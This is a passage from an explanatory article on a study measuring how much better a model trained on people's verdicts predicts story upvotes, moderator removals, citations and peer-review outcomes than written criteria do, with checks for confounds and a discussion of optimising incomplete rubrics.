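The researchers also used written criteria to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities. With one set of weights for all four, the criteria had an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. Fitting the same criteria separately to each community raised the AUCs to between 0.70 and 0.84. Most of the apparent gap arose because the communities cared about different criteria. But in eight other tasks, fitting separate models to subfields, such as genres for story upvotes, didn't close the gap.

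A gap for a group is also weak evidence of whether any one member can state her own standard. A reader who upvotes every story with a dragon in it may know that she does. The researchers checked whether the full model had merely learned the tastes of people who judge often. On a mathematics site where users can offer a bounty for the best answer, the gap was 0.029 for users whose choices had appeared in training and 0.032 for those whose choices hadn't, which suggests that the model learned something many users share. But the researchers acknowledge that they need individual verdicts to separate a shared, unwritten preference from differences between individuals, and they have those only for peer review.

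### Whether better criteria would close the gap

The people whose verdicts Spangher and colleagues studied did not have to state a standard. The criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, or from language models that looked for patterns in the texts and verdicts. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might write better criteria, which would make the true gap smaller. But the voters might never have thought of the criteria that the search found, so their own statements could miss even more.

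The researchers tested whether they had searched enough. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they projected a limit of 0.668. They also borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a large share of the latest catch is new, many species probably remain. With G as the improvement from the last round of searching and μ as the share of that round's proposals that were new, the main part of their estimate for the value still to be found is

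G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added 0.006 to the AUC and 40% of its proposals were new, the remaining criteria should add at most about 0.006 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.004. On five tasks, including paper citations and press releases, the estimate exceeded 0.05, so more searching might narrow those gaps considerably. The estimate depends on the assumption that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria early. It also leaves out any criterion that an editor would propose but this kind of search never would.

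The researchers estimate that an ideal judge model would raise the criteria's AUC by at most 0.031, and better wording would raise it by at most 0.05. Neither would close the gap for story upvotes, which is 0.127.

Another experiment suggests that short descriptions of the stories can capture much of what the criteria missed. A language model that hadn't seen the votes described each story in about 60 words. A model trained on these descriptions and the votes reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore preserved about 77% of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. They mostly reported each story's events and style. In a sample that the researchers read, for example, 41% of the descriptions of upvoted stories mentioned a comic twist or something similar, compared with 31% of the others.

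So a short description can preserve most of what readers respond to, but the model still had to learn from their votes how they would respond. The checker may be in a similar position if she can describe everything in a cold reply but can't say when those details make it too cold.

Readers of the texts that the criteria misjudged found examples of why such a rule is hard to write. On the mathematics site, some answers give only a hint. Hints made up 60% of the upvoted answers that the criteria had underrated, but only 20% of comparable upvoted answers that the criteria had judged correctly. Voters like some hints and not others, so a criterion will misjudge some of them whether it favours hints or complete answers. When the researchers added such observations to the criteria, the gap shrank on six of fifteen tasks, by at most 0.025.

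### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model might also do better than the criteria by picking up clues to popularity that have nothing to do with quality. A story's posting time and how early it appeared in its thread predicted its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model's 0.792. The full model didn't receive this information directly, but a story's text may contain clues to it.

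Spangher and colleagues found that the gap for stories fell from 0.097 to 0.037 after they allowed for timing and other known distractions. It was between 0.057 and 0.089 when they compared only stories from similar positions in the posting order. Some of the 43% that the criteria missed therefore probably reflects exposure rather than taste, although a gap remains after these checks.

A broader check removed from the full model's scores everything that could be predicted from a list of suspected distractions, such as length. For stories, the list had 70 items and the AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still above the criteria's. But the full model stayed above the criteria in only three of the thirteen tasks checked, and fell to their level or below in the other ten.

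The researchers consider this check too strict, because a longer story may also be better, and removing the effect of length then removes some of the quality too. They therefore treat those ten results as uninformative. That is reasonable, but the check still doesn't confirm the gap in those tasks. One of them is predicting which papers a conference accepts, so part of the large average for peer review comes from a gap that the researchers themselves don't consider settled.

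For citations, a predictor based only on how well cited the most similar papers were did better than all the written criteria, 0.739 to 0.627. Adding this information to the criteria closed 46% of the gap. An experienced researcher also knows which topics attract attention, but it is debatable whether that counts as knowing what makes a paper good.

The researchers also tested whether popular texts had been in the original training data of the language model behind their full model. On the five tasks with enough recent material, the gap was no larger for older texts, which could have been in that data, than for newer ones. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, at least in those tasks.

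Spangher and colleagues measured how much better one trained model predicts a group's verdicts than another model does by applying a large set of criteria. They write that this gap is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it". They argue by ruling out other explanations, so their case is only as strong as their list of alternatives, and they found that some of those alternatives contributed to the gap in particular tasks.

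### Selecting by what somebody has written down

Whatever causes the gap, it affects which stories are chosen. The researchers used each predictor to pick the best story for each of 523 prompts that had both popular and less popular stories. The full model's pick was popular 73% of the time and the criteria's pick 67%, compared with 54% for random picks. When only one of the two picks was popular, it was the full model's 101 times and the criteria's 69 times.

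They also argue that emphasising written criteria loses the preferences that nobody has written down, while the reverse doesn't happen. To test this, they collected stories, jokes and mathematics answers by people and language models, and had both predictors rank the candidates for each prompt. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model's was a first-person story without dialogue. Each ranked the other's top choice around tenth out of 22. In general, the criteria gave more weight to rising action and a payoff, and the full model to rhythm, ambiguity and voice.

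Across 852 sets of candidates, the full model's favourite ranked on average at the 71st percentile when scored by the criteria, and the criteria's favourite ranked at the 69th when scored by the full model. The researchers suggest that the full model has learned most of what the criteria measure, so its favourites tend to meet them, while the criteria's favourites can fall short on qualities the criteria leave out. But the difference is only about two points, and it was reversed for mathematics answers. The researchers add that it might come from the coarse four-level scale used to score the criteria. They didn't test which favourites people would prefer or train a model on either set of scores, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of training.

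A 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Spangher and colleagues cite, gives a more general reason to expect a loss. It shows that optimising a measure that omits part of a goal can be worse than not optimising at all. Suppose the shop limits replies to 80 words and rewards only realistic dates, apologies and the absence of blame. At first, the program can improve its replies by cutting empty phrases. After that, it can make room for more detail about dates only by cutting the friendly sentences, because the rubric gives them no weight. Optimising hard for an incomplete rubric can therefore make the replies worse, even if customers care about every criterion in it.

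Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before relying on written criteria. A rubric may be enough if the gap is small, but if it is large, they suggest learning from people's verdicts or leaving the decision to people. Even a small gap can matter, because a slight error can change the winner when the candidates are close. On the mathematics site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, yet picking answers by the criteria instead of the full model lowered the success rate more for accepted answers (6.7 percentage points) than for votes (4.1).
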